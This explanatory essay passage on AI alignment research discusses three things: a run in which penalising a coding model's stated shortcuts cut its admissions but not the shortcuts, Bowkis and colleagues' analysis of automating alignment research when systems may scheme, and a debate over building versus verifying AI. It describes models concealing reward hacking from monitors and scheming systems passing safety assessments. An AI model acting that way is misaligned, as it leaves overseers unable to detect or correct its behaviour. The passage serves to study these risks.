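or roughly four times as many. A team that monitored only the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is fair evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. But the result comes from one small run and concerns a penalty on what a model writes. It does not show that penalising the shortcuts themselves would have had the same effect, so both sides of the dispute over feedback can accept it. For someone who runs a coding agent, the practical lesson is to keep at least one source of evidence that nothing in the loop rewards or penalises, because an agent whose admissions cause it to fail will tend to produce fewer of them.

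### Research on alignment, where the trial itself is dangerous

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. Several AI developers hope to automate much of it, with each generation of agents helping to make the next one safe. Bowkis and colleagues ask what would happen if those agents were honest but made mistakes.

In this account, people and copies of Agent N study the next system, Agent N+1, and estimate the probability that it is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If this overall safety assessment is good enough, Agent N+1 goes into use and helps to assess Agent N+2.

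Nobody can measure this property directly, because doing so would require putting the system where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers must instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, because human opinion about them is systematically flawed and a reviewer's approval does not indicate that the answer is right.

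They grant that other sciences cope with poor judgement by trying again. Physicists accepted for decades that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory made them abandon the idea. Correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead people to start using a misaligned system, and an experiment that later revealed the error would come too late.

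Combining the evidence is a separate difficulty. Suppose ten studies each look for scheming, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. But suppose that all ten rest on one theory of how AI systems behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false every study misses. The chance that all ten miss is then about 10%. Nothing is wrong with any single study, and the assessment is still far too confident.

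Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make both problems worse. Its mistakes may not resemble human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers don't catch. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, and they can produce more papers than people have time to read.

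This argument is about what could happen, and its authors support it more with examples from current models than with measurements. They also say that misbehaviour in current systems is often easy to catch. They propose ways to test the argument. One is to give agents research problems that have since been solved, but whose solutions the models cannot have seen, and compare the results. Another applies the planted-fault test for programs to research: a red team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers, and a blue team tries to find them.

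Automation already works for the parts of alignment research that have a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents reduced ten measurable faults in AI models and were compared against a baseline of ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The paper warns that these scores are only proxies for how a system behaves in use, that the methods may harm unmeasured abilities, and that the results may not extend to research that is open-ended and hard to supervise. Alignment work therefore divides much as the steps of the software loop do, except that nobody can complete the last step by putting the system into use and waiting for complaints.

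### Whether building is the disaster

In *Design, Implement and Verify*, part of a dispute over this question from around 2022, rwallace argues that AI is software, so its design, implementation and verification have to develop together, as is usual for software. The essay cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. If safety is such a property, nobody can always determine whether an arbitrary finished system is safe. Programmers can still verify their programs because they develop their understanding of a program as they build it. rwallace concludes that neither pure thought nor inspecting an opaque system afterwards can solve alignment, and that halting development would remove the only way to learn.

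One critic replies that Rice's theorem proves less than this. It applies equally to the property "adds two numbers", yet people build working calculators, because they need one program they can verify, not a method for judging all programs. A verifier can also return "I don't know" in difficult cases. This reply weakens the appeal to Rice's theorem more than it weakens rwallace's advice, which is roughly to find one verifiable program.

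Another commenter objects to the comparison with ordinary software. If a team builds an accounts system before it has thought enough about the design, it wastes time and money. With a general AI system, the implementation step may itself be the disaster. The commenter compares two approaches:

- A has a 1% chance of working, and nobody dies in the attempt.
- B has a 10% chance of working if the team gets to finish, but a 95% chance of killing everyone first.

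B's overall chance of success is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, half of A's 1%, although B's method is ten times better. The numbers are invented, and rwallace rejects the 1%, putting A's chance at zero if it means deducing the entire design before building anything. Even then, B would not be the obvious choice, because if A fails, people can still look for a third approach.

The commenter and rwallace end up closer than they began. The commenter accepts that solving alignment will require writing a lot of code, much of it closely related to AI, and rwallace agrees that the repeated step should not include building a full superhuman system. Both could support experimenting on weaker systems, where Bowkis and colleagues say researchers can now test their methods reliably.

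Such tests rely on the domain assumption that a method which works on a weaker system will also work on a stronger one. Bowkis and colleagues warn that current methods may stop working once systems surpass people. An engineer who doubts an assumption about tyres can test them on a wet runway, but the direct way to test this assumption is to build a system that surpasses people.
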